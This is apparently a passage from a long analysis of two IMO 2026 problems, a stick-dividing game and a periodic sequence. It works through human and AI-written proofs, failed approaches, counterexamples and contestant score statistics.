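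Chen treats this as clear, but induction on the number of pieces proves it. Assume the rule holds for any smaller number of pieces, and suppose Liu is about to choose. Xiang moves next, so by assumption he will get the longest, third longest, fifth longest and so on of the remaining pieces. If Liu takes a piece other than the longest, every place in that order holds a piece at least as long as if he had taken the longest. With pieces of 5, 4, 2 and 1, for example, taking the 5 leaves 4, 2 and 1, so Xiang gets 4 + 1 = 5. Taking the 2 leaves 5, 4 and 1, so he gets 5 + 1 = 6. Taking the longest piece therefore leaves Xiang with the smallest total and Liu with the largest.

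Only the marks now matter. The convenient quantity to follow is the gap, which is Liu's total minus Xiang's:

$$G = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 + \cdots.$$

The two totals add up to $2^{n+1}-1$, so Liu gets $2^n$ exactly when the gap is 1. A complete solution has to prove that Xiang can always hold the gap to at most 1, and that Liu can always keep it at 1 or more when the segments are $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^n$.

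Two pieces of equal length don't affect the gap. They are adjacent in the order, so one is added and the other subtracted, and the shorter pieces move down two places and keep their signs. If all the pieces but one form equal pairs, the gap is the length of the remaining piece.

### Xiang's reply: cuts that cancel

Xiang should therefore try to produce equal pairs. Halving a segment produces one pair with one mark, but Liu can leave $n+1$ segments and Xiang has only $n$ marks, so he can't always halve them all. He saves a mark by making some equal pairs from pieces of different segments.

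Take $n = 3$, so the stick has length 15, and suppose that Liu leaves segments of 5.6, 4.4, 3 and 2. Xiang notices that $5.6 + 2 = 7.6$ is close to $4.4 + 3 = 7.4$. He imagines the two groups as two rows, one above the other, with the segments of each row end to end. Wherever one row has a joint or an end, he marks the other row at the same position:

| Distance along the rows | 0 to 4.4 | 4.4 to 5.6 | 5.6 to 7.4 | 7.4 to 7.6 |
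|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row (5.6, then 2) | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Lower row (4.4, then 3) | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | none |

This takes three marks, one in each of the segments 5.6, 3 and 2. Every piece is paired with another except the last, which has length 0.2, so the gap is 0.2 and Liu gets 7.6 instead of 8. The segments don't have to be next to each other on the actual stick, since Xiang only has to measure the right distance along each one.

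The same method works for any two groups that have no segment in common and are not both empty. Chen calls the cuts mirrored and proves that they hold the gap to at most the difference between the sums of the groups. Suppose that the longer row has $p$ segments and the shorter one $q$. The rows have $p-1$ and $q-1$ joints, and the end of the shorter row requires one more mark. Xiang halves each of the $n+1-p-q$ segments outside the two groups. In total he needs at most

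$$(p+q-1)+(n+1-p-q) = n$$

marks, which is exactly his allowance.

Sometimes the longer row has joints beyond the end of the shorter one. These joints have nothing to mirror onto, so Xiang uses the spare mark from each to halve the segment after it. Only the part between the end of the shorter row and the first of these joints remains without a partner, and it is shorter than the difference between the rows. If the shorter group is empty, Xiang leaves one segment of the other group whole and halves the rest, as he did for $n = 1$ when $a$ was more than 2.

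When both groups contain segments, Xiang can do without one mark. In the example, he could leave the segment of length 2 whole instead of cutting it into 1.8 and 0.2. The pieces would be 4.4, 4.4, 2, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.2, and the gap would still be $2 - 1.8 = 0.2$. He therefore needs the last mark only when one group is empty.

### The pigeonhole step

Xiang still needs two groups whose sums differ by at most 1, whatever segments Liu leaves. If Liu makes fewer than $n$ marks, there are at most $n$ segments, and Xiang can halve each one to make the two sums equal. The remaining case is $n+1$ segments.

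By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more objects than boxes, at least two objects must share a box. Here the objects are the sums of all groups of segments, including the empty group, whose sum is 0. Each segment is either in a group or not, so there are $2^{n+1}$ groups. Their sums all lie between 0 and $2^{n+1}-1$, the length of the stick. This range can be divided into $2^{n+1}-1$ boxes of length 1. There is one more sum than boxes, so two different groups have sums in the same box, and these sums differ by at most 1.

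The two groups may overlap, but Xiang can drop any segment that belongs to both, since this lowers both sums equally. For $n = 2$ and segments of 3, 2.5 and 1.5, the eight sums are

$$0,\quad 1.5,\quad 2.5,\quad 3,\quad 4,\quad 4.5,\quad 5.5,\quad 7.$$

The sums 4 and 4.5 come from the groups $\{2.5, 1.5\}$ and $\{3, 1.5\}$. Xiang sets aside the shared 1.5 and compares 2.5 with 3. He then cuts the 3 into 2.5 and 0.5 and halves the 1.5, which limits the gap to 0.5.

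The counting also shows why powers of two are Liu's only optimal choice. When the $2^{n+1}$ sums are listed in increasing order, the $2^{n+1}-1$ steps between neighbours add up to $2^{n+1}-1$, so their average is 1. If any step is shorter than 1, Xiang can use the two groups on either side of it to get a gap below 1. Liu must therefore make every step exactly 1, so the sums are $0, 1, 2, 3$ and so on, with no repeats. The shortest segment has to be 1. To get the sum 2 without repeating the sum 1, Liu needs a segment of 2. These two segments together make 3, so the next has to be 4, and so on up to $2^n$. A contestant who finds Xiang's strategy can therefore derive Liu's from it. The segments can be in any order along the stick.

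### Why matching the two longest pieces fails

Many solvers looked for a strategy that Xiang could carry out one mark at a time. Chen describes a common type. At each step, Xiang takes the two longest pieces that have no equal partner yet, $a \ge b$, and does one of two things:

- He halves $a$, so that $a$ disappears from the calculation.
- He cuts $a$ into $b$ and $a - b$, so that the two pieces of length $b$ cancel and only $a-b$ remains.

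Either way, the number of unmatched pieces falls by one. Liu left $n+1$ segments, so after $n$ steps one unmatched piece remains, and its length is the gap.

The idea is tempting because it works in small cases. For $n = 1$ it is essentially the strategy described earlier, and going through the cases for $n = 2$ and $n = 3$ shows that some sequence of choices always holds the gap to 1 or less. It breaks down when Liu leaves these five segments:

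$$12.80,\quad 6.42,\quad 5.35,\quad 4.34,\quad 2.09.$$

Chen's notes label this example $n = 5$ and count $2^5 = 32$ outcomes, which is a slip. Five segments come from four marks, so $n = 4$ and there are $2^4 = 16$ outcomes. The total length of the segments, $31 = 2^5 - 1$, also belongs to $n = 4$. The example itself is sound, since all 16 outcomes exceed 1:

| First two steps | Unmatched pieces | Possible gaps after four steps |
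|---|---|---|
| Halve 12.80, halve 6.42 | 5.35, 4.34, 2.09 | 2.09, 2.25, 1.01, 1.08 |
| Cut 6.42 from 12.80, halve the remaining 6.38 | 5.35, 4.34, 2.09 | 2.09, 2.25, 1.01, 1.08 |
| Halve 12.80, cut 5.35 from 6.42 | 4.34, 2.09, 1.07 | 1.07, 1.02, 1.07, 1.18 |
| Cut 6.42 from 12.80, cut 5.35 from the remaining 6.38 | 4.34, 2.09, 1.03 | 1.03, 1.06, 1.03, 1.22 |

Xiang can do far better. The segments 4.34 and 2.09 add up to 6.43, only 0.01 more than the segment 6.42. He cuts 6.42 into 4.34 and 2.08, cuts 2.09 into 2.08 and 0.01, and halves both 12.80 and 5.35. This takes four marks and leaves a gap of 0.01.

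The step-by-step rule cannot find this because it uses only the two longest pieces at each step. After Xiang halves 12.80, the rule allows him only to halve 6.42 or set it against 5.35, but he needs to set it against 4.34 and 2.09 together. Five segments allow 121 different comparisons between two groups, since each segment can go in one group, the other or neither. The rule reaches at most 16 of these comparisons, while the pigeonhole argument covers all of them.

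### Why Liu can always keep a gap of 1

The other half of the proof has to cover every possible reply by Xiang. Suppose that $n = 3$, Liu leaves segments of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and Xiang cuts the 8 into 4 and 4, the 4 into 2.9 and 1.1, and the 2 into 1.6 and 0.4. Chen uses this example to illustrate his argument. The players then choose as follows:

| Liu takes | From segment | Xiang takes | From segment | Difference |
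|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | nothing | none | 0.4 |

The differences add up to the gap, 1.8. None of them can be negative, because Liu always chooses first and takes the longer piece.

Chen turns such a table into a graph, a set of dots with lines between them. He draws a dot for each segment and an extra dot of length 0 for the missing piece in the last row. Each row of the table becomes a line between the segments its two pieces came from. The first row gives a line from 8 back to itself. The others join 4 to 2, 4 to 1, and 2 to the extra dot.

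For general $n$, there are at most $2n+1$ pieces. We add pieces of length 0, all belonging to the extra dot, until there are $2n+2$ pieces, which form $n+1$ rows. The graph therefore has $n+1$ lines but $n+2$ dots.

The graph has fewer lines than dots, so some connected part of it must be a tree, meaning that it has no closed loops. Connecting $v$ dots takes at least $v-1$ lines, and a closed loop requires at least one more. If every connected part contained a loop, each would have at least as many lines as dots, and so would the whole graph. In the example, the dot for 8 has a loop, while the dots for 4, 2, 1 and 0 form a tree with three lines.

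The dots of a tree can have two colours in such a way that every line joins dots of different colours. One starts anywhere and changes colour along each line, and without loops this never leads to a conflict. In the example, 4 and the extra dot have one colour, and 2 and 1 have the other. Now add the segments of one colour and subtract those of the other:

$$4 + 0 - 2 - 1 = (2.9 - 1.6) + (1.1 - 1) - 0.4 = 1.3 + 0.1 - 0.4 = 1.$$

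The middle of this equation groups the lengths on the left side by rows of the table. Every piece of a segment in the tree appears in exactly one row, and its partner comes from a segment of the other colour. Each row therefore contributes its difference, with a plus or a minus sign. The total is at most the sum with all plus signs, which is at most $G$.

This proves a general statement. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest absolute value we can get by giving one or more of Liu's segments plus or minus signs and adding them up. Each such absolute value is the difference in total length between two groups of segments. Then the gap is at least $\Delta$, whatever Xiang does. The tree always includes at least one real segment, because every dot has a line and there is only one extra dot.

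If the segments are $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^n$, then $\Delta = 1$. In any signed sum, the smaller segments cannot cancel the largest, say $2^N$, because they total at most $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1$. At least 1 is left over, so Liu can always keep a gap of 1, which completes the proof.

For other divisions too, Xiang can use mirrored cuts to reduce the gap to the difference between the sums of any two separate groups of segments. The smallest such difference is $\Delta$, so if Liu uses all $n$ of his marks, best play always leads to a gap of exactly $\Delta$. Liu's task is therefore to choose segments that make $\Delta$ as large as possible.

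For powers of two, a solver can leave out the colours and, once there is a tree, look only at its longest segment, which is 4 in the example. Its pieces, 2.9 and 1.1, have partners of 1.6 and 1. All the partners come from shorter segments of the tree, so they add up to at most $1 + 2 = 3$. The pieces of the longest segment add up to 4, so the differences in those two rows must add up to at least 1, and in the example they add up to 1.4.

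### A shorter proof for powers of two

Chen also gives a proof of Liu's half that uses no graph at all. It puts a limit on what Xiang can have after each of his turns. For segments of 8, 4, 2 and 1, his first piece is at most 4, his first two pieces add up to at most $4 + 2 = 6$, and his first three to at most $4 + 2 + 1 = 7$. Liu then has at least 8. In general, the claim is that

$$x_2 + x_4 + \dots + x_{2k} \le 2^{n-1} + 2^{n-2} + \dots + 2^{n-k}$$

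for every $k$ from 1 to $n$.

The first step illustrates the idea. Xiang's first piece has length at most 4. If it were longer, Liu's first piece would also be longer than 4, because Liu chose before him. But only the segment of length 8 can contain a piece longer than 4, and it does not have room for two of them.

Now suppose that the claim fails for some $k$, and take the smallest such $k$. The limit held after $k-1$ turns and fails after $k$, so Xiang's latest piece, $x_{2k}$, must be longer than $2^{n-k}$. The players take pieces in order of length, so all $2k$ pieces taken so far are longer than $2^{n-k}$. They can only have come from the $k$ longest segments, which are

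$$2^{n-k+1},\quad 2^{n-k+2},\quad \dots,\quad 2^n.$$

In each round, Liu's piece was at least as long as Xiang's. Xiang therefore has at most half of the total length of these segments, and half of that total is

$$2^{n-k} + 2^{n-k+1} + \dots + 2^{n-1}.$$

This is exactly the limit that he was supposed to have exceeded, which is a contradiction.

After $n$ turns, Xiang has at most $2^{n-1} + \dots + 2 + 1 = 2^n - 1$. He gets nothing after that, because there are at most $2n+1$ pieces. Liu gets the rest of the stick, which is at least $2^n$.

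This proof is much easier to write correctly. It works only because doubling matches the halving at the end, so it gives no information about other ways of marking the stick.

### Which half requires the harder idea

The hard part of Xiang's half is probably realising that he should choose two groups to compare from all the segments at once, before he makes any marks. A solver is more likely to build a strategy step by step, and the five-segment example shows that this can look convincing through $n = 3$ and still be wrong. Once a solver has thought of comparing two groups, the mirrored cuts are easy to check, and Chen calls the pigeonhole argument standard.

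Liu's half is not routine either, since Chen describes both the graph argument and the shorter proof as tricky, but a solver can approach it in more ways. Chen mentions a third, more straightforward proof by induction on $n$. The solver must prove the statement about $\Delta$ for all segments, which is easy to miss. Induction on the powers of two alone does not work, presumably because the remaining lengths are no longer powers of two after one step.

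The problem was also hard for AI systems. The official entry of Moshkov and colleagues scored one point, and continuing the search past the deadline did not raise that score. None of the eighteen runs of weaker models in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) solved the problem.

### The route of K2-Horizon-7B

*Magenta* prints a complete proof by K2-Horizon-7B, which follows the same general plan as Chen's but differs in some details.

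The model's proof is more detailed. It proves by induction that both players should take the longest piece, and it states the rule about equal pairs as a separate lemma. For Liu's half, it uses the graph argument with the same extra dot and the same two colours, but applies it only to powers of two. It then finishes by noting that every whole number has just one binary expansion, so two separate groups of different powers of two cannot have equal sums. The proof also unnecessarily derives that the graph has at least one connected part, which is obvious and is not used later.

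The main difference is in Xiang's half. Chen lets whole segments stick out beyond the shorter row and has Xiang halve them. K2-Horizon-7B avoids this case by choosing a pair of groups with the fewest segments in total among all pairs whose sums differ by at most the target gap. If a whole segment of the longer row stuck out, the segments from there to the end of the row would add up to less than the target gap. These segments and the empty group would then form a pair with fewer segments, contradicting the original choice. The unmatched part therefore always lies inside a single segment. This adds a paragraph to the proof but makes the marks easier to count.

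The text shows signs of revision. Just before the construction of Xiang's marks, there is an emphatic statement that positions along the two rows are not positions on the real stick, followed by the odd instruction "Retain Claim 2". This reads like a reply to criticism of an earlier draft. It fits the computation record, in which Problems 3 and 6 used the most tokens and required the most self-correction.

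Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, marked the finished proofs with several published solutions for comparison, and a former IMO medallist marked them independently. There is little reason to doubt the proof, but it is less clear how much the model discovered unaided. Its graph argument resembles Chen's and even uses the same term, "dummy vertex", for the extra dot. Chen writes that some of the ideas in his solution differ from those in the official solutions. In the Magenta procedure, the model that writes the proof receives only the problem and feedback on its failed attempts, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. However, *Magenta* appeared in September, two months after solutions began to circulate.

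## Problem 6: a sequence that must repeat its pattern

Problem 6, the last problem of the contest, came from Hung-Hsun Hans Yu of Taiwan, according to Chen's notes. It starts with any integer $a_1$ greater than 1 and builds an infinite sequence by one rule. Each new term $a_{n+1}$ is the smallest integer larger than $a_n$ that shares a factor with every earlier term, which means that

$$\gcd(a_{n+1},a_i)>1\quad\text{for } i=1,2,\dots,n.$$

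Here and below, "sharing a factor" always means a common factor greater than 1. Contestants must prove that there are positive integers $T$ and $L$ with

$$a_{n+T}=a_n+L$$

for every positive integer $n$. In other words, the sequence repeats its pattern every $T$ terms, shifted up by $L$.

The problem is hard because every new term adds a condition on all later terms. A proof has to show that only finitely many of these conditions matter.

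Every term shares a factor with $a_1$, so every multiple of $a_1$ shares a factor with every term. The next multiple of $a_1$ is therefore always a candidate for the next term, so the sequence never ends and consecutive terms differ by at most $a_1$.

### Starting with 4 and with 15

If $a_1 = 4$, every later term must be even, because 2 is the only prime factor of 4. All even numbers share the factor 2, so the sequence is 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on, with $T = 1$ and $L = 2$.

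Chen's example, $a_1 = 15$, is more interesting. The numbers 16 and 17 share no factor with 15, but 18 does. Next, 19 fails and 20 works, since it shares 5 with 15 and 2 with 18. The number 21 shares 3 with both 15 and 18 but nothing with 20, so it fails. Continuing in this way gives

$$15,\ 18,\ 20,\ 24,\ 30,\ 36,\ 40,\ 42,\quad 45,\ 48,\ 50,\ 54,\ \dots$$

From 45 on, each term is 30 more than the term eight places before it, so $T = 8$ and $L = 30$.

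The pattern comes from the first three terms, $15 = 3\cdot 5$, $18 = 2\cdot 3^2$ and $20 = 2^2\cdot 5$. Every later term must share a prime factor with each of them. A number divisible by at most one of the primes 2, 3 and 5 cannot do this. For example, a number divisible by 2 but not by 3 or 5 shares no prime factor with 15. Every term must therefore be divisible by at least two of the three primes, and so by 6, 10 or 15.

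Conversely, any two numbers that are each divisible by at least two of the three primes share one of those primes. So every number from 15 on that is divisible by 6, 10 or 15 is in the sequence. Whether a number is divisible by 6, 10 or 15 depends only on its remainder on division by 30, and eight of the 30 possible remainders qualify.

### When one term makes another irrelevant

The term $42 = 2\cdot 3\cdot 7$ has no effect on later terms, although it seems to bring in a new prime, 7. Later terms must already share a factor with 18, so each is divisible by 2 or 3. Both primes divide 42, so each later term also shares a factor with 42.

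In general, an earlier term makes a later term irrelevant if every prime factor of the earlier term also divides the later one. A term is relevant if no earlier term does this to it. (Chen calls such terms minimal.) For $a_1 = 15$, the first eight terms compare as follows:

| Term | Prime factors | An earlier term that makes it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3, 5 | none |
| 18 | 2, 3 | none |
| 20 | 2, 5 | none |
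| 24 | 2, 3 | 18 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 15 |
| 36 | 2, 3 | 18 |
| 40 | 2, 5 | 20 |
| 42 | 2, 3, 7 | 18 |

If the term that makes another irrelevant is itself irrelevant, we can go back to an even earlier term. This must end at a relevant term, because there are only finitely many earlier terms. So every irrelevant term is divisible by all the prime factors of some earlier relevant term.

### Only relevant terms decide membership

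For an integer $x \ge a_1$, the following three statements are equivalent:

- $x$ is a term of the sequence.
- $x$ shares a factor with every term.
- $x$ shares a factor with every relevant term smaller than $x$.

The first statement implies the second because the rule makes any two terms share a factor. The second clearly implies the third.

To show that the third implies the first, suppose that $x$ shares a factor with every smaller relevant term. Then $x$ also shares a factor with every smaller irrelevant term. If $x$ were not a term, it would lie strictly between two neighbouring terms $a_n$ and $a_{n+1}$. But $x$ shares a factor with all of $a_1,\dots,a_n$, so $a_{n+1}$ would not be the smallest possible choice, which is a contradiction.

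Chen gives a longer version of this list for all $x \ge 1$, which is a slip. When $a_1 = 15$, 6 shares a factor with every term but is too small to be a term. His proof later uses the correct condition, $x \ge a_1$.

### No relevant term has a large prime factor

We call a prime large if it is greater than $a_1^2$. The main claim is that a term divisible by a large prime is never relevant. The proof is by induction on the position of the term. The claim holds for $a_1$, since $a_1$ has no prime factor larger than itself. We now assume the claim for all terms before $a_n$.

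Suppose that a large prime $p$ divides $a_n$, and write $a_n = pc$. We want to find a smaller term whose prime factors all divide $a_n$. The obvious candidate is $c$, but it may be smaller than $a_1$, so we make it larger without introducing a new prime.

The terms $a_n$ and $a_1$ share a prime factor $q$. It is at most $a_1$, so it is not $p$, and it must divide $c$. The numbers

$$c,\quad qc,\quad q^2c,\quad q^3c,\quad\dots$$

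all have the same prime factors as $c$. Let $b$ be the first of them that is at least $a_1$. If $b = c$, then $b$ is clearly smaller than $a_n$. Otherwise the number before $b$ was less than $a_1$, so

$$b < q\,a_1\le a_1^2 < p\le a_n.$$

In both cases, $a_1 \le b < a_n$.

We still have to show that $b$ is a term. By the previous step, we only have to check that $b$ shares a factor with each relevant term $a_i$ smaller than $b$. Such a term comes before $a_n$, so by the induction assumption it has no large prime factor, and $p$ does not divide it. But $a_i$ and $a_n$ share a prime factor, and since this prime is not $p$, it divides $c$ and therefore $b$. Hence $b$ is a term, and it makes $a_n$ irrelevant.

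For $a_1 = 15$, the smallest large prime is 227, and $1362 = 227\cdot 6$ is a term. The factor $c = 6$ is too small, but 3 divides both 15 and 1362. Multiplying 6 by 3 gives 18, which is a term and makes 1362 irrelevant.

Chen remarks that with a little more care the limit $a_1^2$ can be lowered to $a_1$. The only case that needs attention is $b = q^kc$ with $k\ge 1$. Since $q$ divides $c$, it is at most $c$, so

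$$q^k\le q^{k-1}c < a_1 < p.$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives $b < a_n$ again, and the rest of the proof does not change.

### From finitely many primes to T and L

Let $L$ be the product of all primes up to $a_1^2$. Every prime factor of a relevant term divides $L$. If $x \ge a_1$, then $x$ and $x + L$ are divisible by the same primes up to $a_1^2$. They therefore share factors with the same relevant terms, and $x$ is a term exactly when $x + L$ is.

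Let $T$ be the number of terms from $a_1$ up to $a_1 + L - 1$. The next term is $a_1 + L$, so $a_{1+T} = a_1 + L$. Adding $L$ to every term of the sequence gives exactly the terms from $a_1+L$ on, in the same order. Hence $a_{n+T} = a_n + L$ for every $n$, which completes the proof.

This $L$ is usually far larger than necessary, but contestants only have to show that some shift works. For $a_1 = 15$, $L$ is the product of 48 primes and has 87 digits. With the smaller limit $a_1$, $L$ is $2\cdot3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot11\cdot13 = 30{,}030$ and $T$ is 8,008. Both values of $L$ are multiples of 30.

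### A tempting generalisation that is false

Since only prime factors matter, a solver may want to replace each term by the set of its prime factors, so that 42 becomes $\{2,3,7\}$. Let $\mathcal F$ be the family of all the sets obtained from one sequence. It has a simple property:

> A finite set of primes belongs to $\mathcal F$ exactly when it has a prime in common with every set in $\mathcal F$.

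This follows from the first two equivalent statements above, because every nonempty finite set of primes is the set of prime factors of some integer larger than $a_1$.

A set in $\mathcal F$ is minimal if no smaller set in $\mathcal F$ lies inside it. For $a_1 = 15$, the minimal sets are $\{2,3\}$, $\{2,5\}$ and $\{3,5\}$. If every family with the property had only finitely many minimal sets, the problem's claim would follow without further use of the sizes of the numbers. Chen reports that some coordinators tried to prove this general statement, which is false.

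Chen does not print a counterexample, but pairing up the primes gives one:

$$(2,3),\quad(5,7),\quad(11,13),\quad(17,19),\quad\dots$$

Whether a finite set belongs to the new family depends on the first pair, in order, from which it does not contain exactly one prime. The set belongs if it contains both primes of that pair and does not belong if it contains neither. For example, $\{2,5,7\}$ belongs because it has one prime from the first pair and both from the second. The set $\{2,5\}$ does not belong because it has one prime from each of the first two pairs and none from the third.

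Any two sets in this family share a prime. If both stop at the same pair, both contain the whole pair. If one stops earlier, it contains both primes of its stopping pair, and the other set contains one of them.

A set outside the family always misses some set inside it. To build such a set, take the opposite prime from each pair before the stopping pair, and then take both primes of the stopping pair. For $\{2,5\}$ this gives $\{3,7,11,13\}$. The family therefore has the required property, but its minimal sets never run out:

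$$\{2,3\},\quad\{2,5,7\},\quad\{3,5,7\},\quad\{2,5,11,13\},\quad\dots$$

The problem's rule can even produce this family if we go through the integers in a different order. Before each number whose prime factors do not form a set in the family, we place a number from the family that shares no prime factor with it. For example, 105 comes before 2, 70 before 3, and 6 before 5. Then 2, 3 and 5 all fail the rule, and the accepted numbers are exactly those in the family.

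This cannot happen in the usual order, because the smaller number $b$ in the main claim comes before $a_n$. In another order, $b$ might come after $a_n$, and by then an accepted number might already exclude it.

Order also affects ordinary sequences. If $a_1 = 105$, the first terms are 105, 108, 110, 112, 114, 120, 126 and 130. The number $231 = 3\cdot7\cdot11$ shares a prime factor with each of the first seven but not with 130, so it is not a term. If 231 were tested before 130, it would be accepted and 130 would be rejected.

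### Where an incomplete proof can look complete

Because the generalisation is false, any proposed solution that never uses the order of the integers must contain an error. A proof needs the order to show that $\mathcal F$ has its simple property, and again to limit the primes, as the main claim does when it finds $b < a_n$. The first use is not enough because the counterexample has the simple property too.

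The gap can be a single sentence. A solver might write that only finitely many primes matter, call their product $L$, and then derive $T$ correctly. Most of the text would be right, but the solver would have assumed the hardest part of the problem.

Other gaps come from arguments that are true at each step but fail for the whole sequence. For any fixed $n$, the numbers that share a factor with each of $a_1,\dots,a_n$ form a repeating pattern. But each new term can bring in a new prime and lengthen the pattern, so proving that the full sequence repeats also requires a limit on the primes.

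A solver could also start from the fact that neighbouring terms are at most $a_1$ apart. Only finitely many gaps are then possible, so by the pigeonhole principle some gap occurs infinitely often. This does not prove that the gaps repeat in a fixed cycle, because each gap depends on all the earlier terms, not just the previous gap.

A smaller mistake in the induction is to remove $p$ from $a_n$ and stop at $c$, which may not be a term. For example, $c = 6$ is not a term when $a_1 = 15$. Multiplying by $q$ easily fixes this. A solver might also prove repetition only after all the relevant terms have appeared, while the problem asks for it from $a_1$ on.

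### The proof by K2-Horizon-7B

No proof of Problem 6 by Celia or dots-note-3.0 appears to be public. *Magenta* includes one by K2-Horizon-7B. That proof establishes the limit on the primes by a different method from Chen's.

In the model's proof, an integer greater than 1 is good if it shares a factor with every term. Good numbers can be smaller than $a_1$. For example, 6 and 10 are good when $a_1 = 15$. A good number is a core if it has no smaller good divisor. The cores in this example are 6, 10 and 15, the three numbers that describe the sequence. Chen's relevant terms are instead 15, 18 and 20.

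Any two good numbers $x$ and $y$ share a factor. The power $y^{a_1+1}$ is good and larger than $a_1$, so it is a term. Since $x$ shares a factor with every term, it shares one with this power and therefore with $y$.

The central step takes a core $d$ and one of its prime factors $p$. If $d = p$, then $p$ divides $a_1$, because $d$ is good. Otherwise, write $d = pe$ with $e > 1$. The number $e$ cannot be good, since $d$ has no smaller good divisor. There are two cases:

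- If $e > a_1$, then $e$ is not a term, so some smaller term shares no factor with it. Let $c$ be a core that divides this term. The good numbers $c$ and $d$ share a prime, and that prime does not divide $e$, so it must be $p$. Hence $p$ also divides $c$, which is a smaller core than $d$.
- If $e \le a_1$, the model uses $e^{a_1+1}$ in place of $e$. This power is larger than $a_1$ and still not good. The same argument gives a core $c$ that is divisible by $p$ and smaller than $e^{a_1+1}$, so $p$ is smaller than $a_1^{a_1+1}$.

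The first case can occur only finitely many times in a row, because the cores keep getting smaller. Every prime factor of a core is therefore below a fixed limit.

For $a_1 = 15$, take the core $d = 10$ with $p = 5$ and $e = 2$. A power of 2 shares no prime factor with the term 15, and the only core that divides 15 is 15 itself, which contains the prime 5, as the argument predicts.

Both proofs remove a prime from a number and study the remaining part. Chen enlarges this part and proves that the result is a term, so the original number no longer matters. K2-Horizon-7B proves that the remaining part fails, so the same prime must appear in another core that is either smaller than $d$ or below a fixed limit. Both proofs use the order of the integers through the fact that any integer above $a_1$ that is not a term is coprime to some smaller term.

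This proof shows no sign of coming from Chen's notes, unlike the model's proof of Problem 3, which closely resembles Chen's proof. It could still resemble another published solution.

The model is much less economical with its bounds. It sets $B = a_1^{a_1+1}+a_1+2$ and uses the factorial $L = B!$, the product of all integers from 1 to $B$. It then defines $T$ by finding the position of $a_1 + L$ in the sequence and proves $a_{n+T} = a_n + L$ by induction. The resulting shifts are enormous:

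| First term | Smallest possible $L$ | $L$ from primes up to $a_1$ | $L$ from primes up to $a_1^2$ | $L$ in K2-Horizon-7B's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 30,030 | $1030!$, which has 2,658 digits |
| 15 | 30 | 30,030 | a number with 87 digits | the factorial of about $6.6\times10^{18}$ |

The model could have lowered its limit to Chen's by using the smallest power of $e$ larger than $a_1$ instead of $e^{a_1+1}$. That power is at most $a_1e$, and so at most $a_1^2$. The exponent $a_1+1$ is simpler to write down because it works for every $e$, and the larger limit doesn't weaken the proof, which only has to show that $L$ exists.

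The Magenta system's Lean check is especially valuable on this problem because the false lemma is so plausible. Language models alone were less reliable judges here. Moshkov and colleagues report that the models overrated NVIDIA's flawed proof.

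## How contestants did on each problem, compared with the two systems

Celia and dots-note-3.0 both scored 42, so each earned 7 points on every problem. The contestants' results varied far more from problem to problem. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) has a page for each team that lists its contestants' points by problem. The table below combines the pages for China, the United States, Russia, North Korea, Switzerland and South Africa with the British Mathematical Olympiad's figures for the United Kingdom. It covers a sample of 42 of the 666 contestants and lists the problems from fewest complete solutions to most.

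| Problem | Mean score in the sample | Contestants with 7 points | Contestants with 0 points | Celia | dots-note-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (dividing a stick) | 2.52 | 8 (19%) | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 (repeating sequence) | 2.48 | 12 (29%) | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 (geometry) | 3.98 | 21 (50%) | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 (functions) | 5.86 | 30 (71%) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 (cutting a triangle) | 6.43 | 36 (86%) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
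| 1 (blackboard) | 6.76 | 38 (90%) | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The sample is much stronger than the whole field. It includes six of the seven contestants with full marks and 20 of the 55 gold medallists. The median total is 28 points in the sample and 16 among all 666 contestants, based on the ranks on the team pages. So the share of all contestants who solved each problem is probably lower than the table shows, especially for the hard problems.

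At most 74% of all contestants can have solved Problem 1, compared with 90% of the sample. Contestants without a medal receive an honourable mention if they solve at least one problem completely. According to *2026年第67届国际数学奥林匹克（IMO2026）闭幕式举行* (任, 2026), a report for China Education News, 349 contestants won medals and 141 received honourable mentions, so the other 176 did not solve any problem completely.

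### How Problems 2, 3 and 6 stand apart

Asia Business Daily's *Korea Achieves Overall Sixth Place at International Mathematical Olympiad* similarly describes Problems 2, 3 and 6 as notably harder than in previous years. The sample supports singling out these three, but Problem 2 was clearly the easiest of them.

Problem 2 mostly separated gold medallists from everyone else. In the sample, 18 of the 20 gold medallists solved it, but only three of the other 22 contestants did. Problems 3 and 6 divided the gold medallists. Eight solved Problem 3, 12 solved Problem 6, and only the six with full marks solved both. None of the other 22 contestants solved either problem.

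It is less certain that Problem 3 was harder than Problem 6. More contestants in the sample solved Problem 6, but its mean score is slightly lower because contestants earned so little partial credit on it. Apart from the 12 who solved it completely, nobody scored more than 2 points. On Problem 3, ten contestants scored between 2 and 6, and five of those scored exactly 4. The marking scheme is not public, but Problem 3 requires a strategy for each of two players, and finding one of them would be an obvious way to earn about half of the points.

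The order also depends on which teams are included. Contestants from China, the United States and Russia wrote 11 of the 12 complete solutions to Problem 6. The IMO's page for Switzerland lists one complete solution to Problem 3 and none to Problem 6. Problem 6 could come last in a sample with fewer of the strongest teams.

Both AI systems scored 7 on every problem, so their scores don't show which problems were hard for them. Knowing how many drafts each problem needed would help, but neither company has published those numbers.

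### The seven contestants with full marks

About 1% of contestants scored 42:

- Leyan Deng, Che Liu and Bolun Zhang of China
- Liam Reddy and Alexander Wang of the United States
- Hyun-joon Lee of South Korea
- Alex Chui of the United Kingdom

At least four of them had competed at an IMO before. Deng also scored 42 in 2025 and is the fifth Chinese contestant to score 42 twice, according to *2026 IMO中国满分屠榜，上海中学横扫金牌，团体总分232分第26次登顶* (钟, 2026). Asia Business Daily reports that Lee won his second gold medal in a row, and the MAA writes that Wang was on the American team for the fourth time. Chui, who is 18, has taken part seven times and won five golds and two silvers. VietNamNet's *Nam sinh 18 tuổi giành 7 huy chương Olympic Toán học* (2026) calls him the only contestant in IMO history with seven medals.

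### What kept strong contestants from 42

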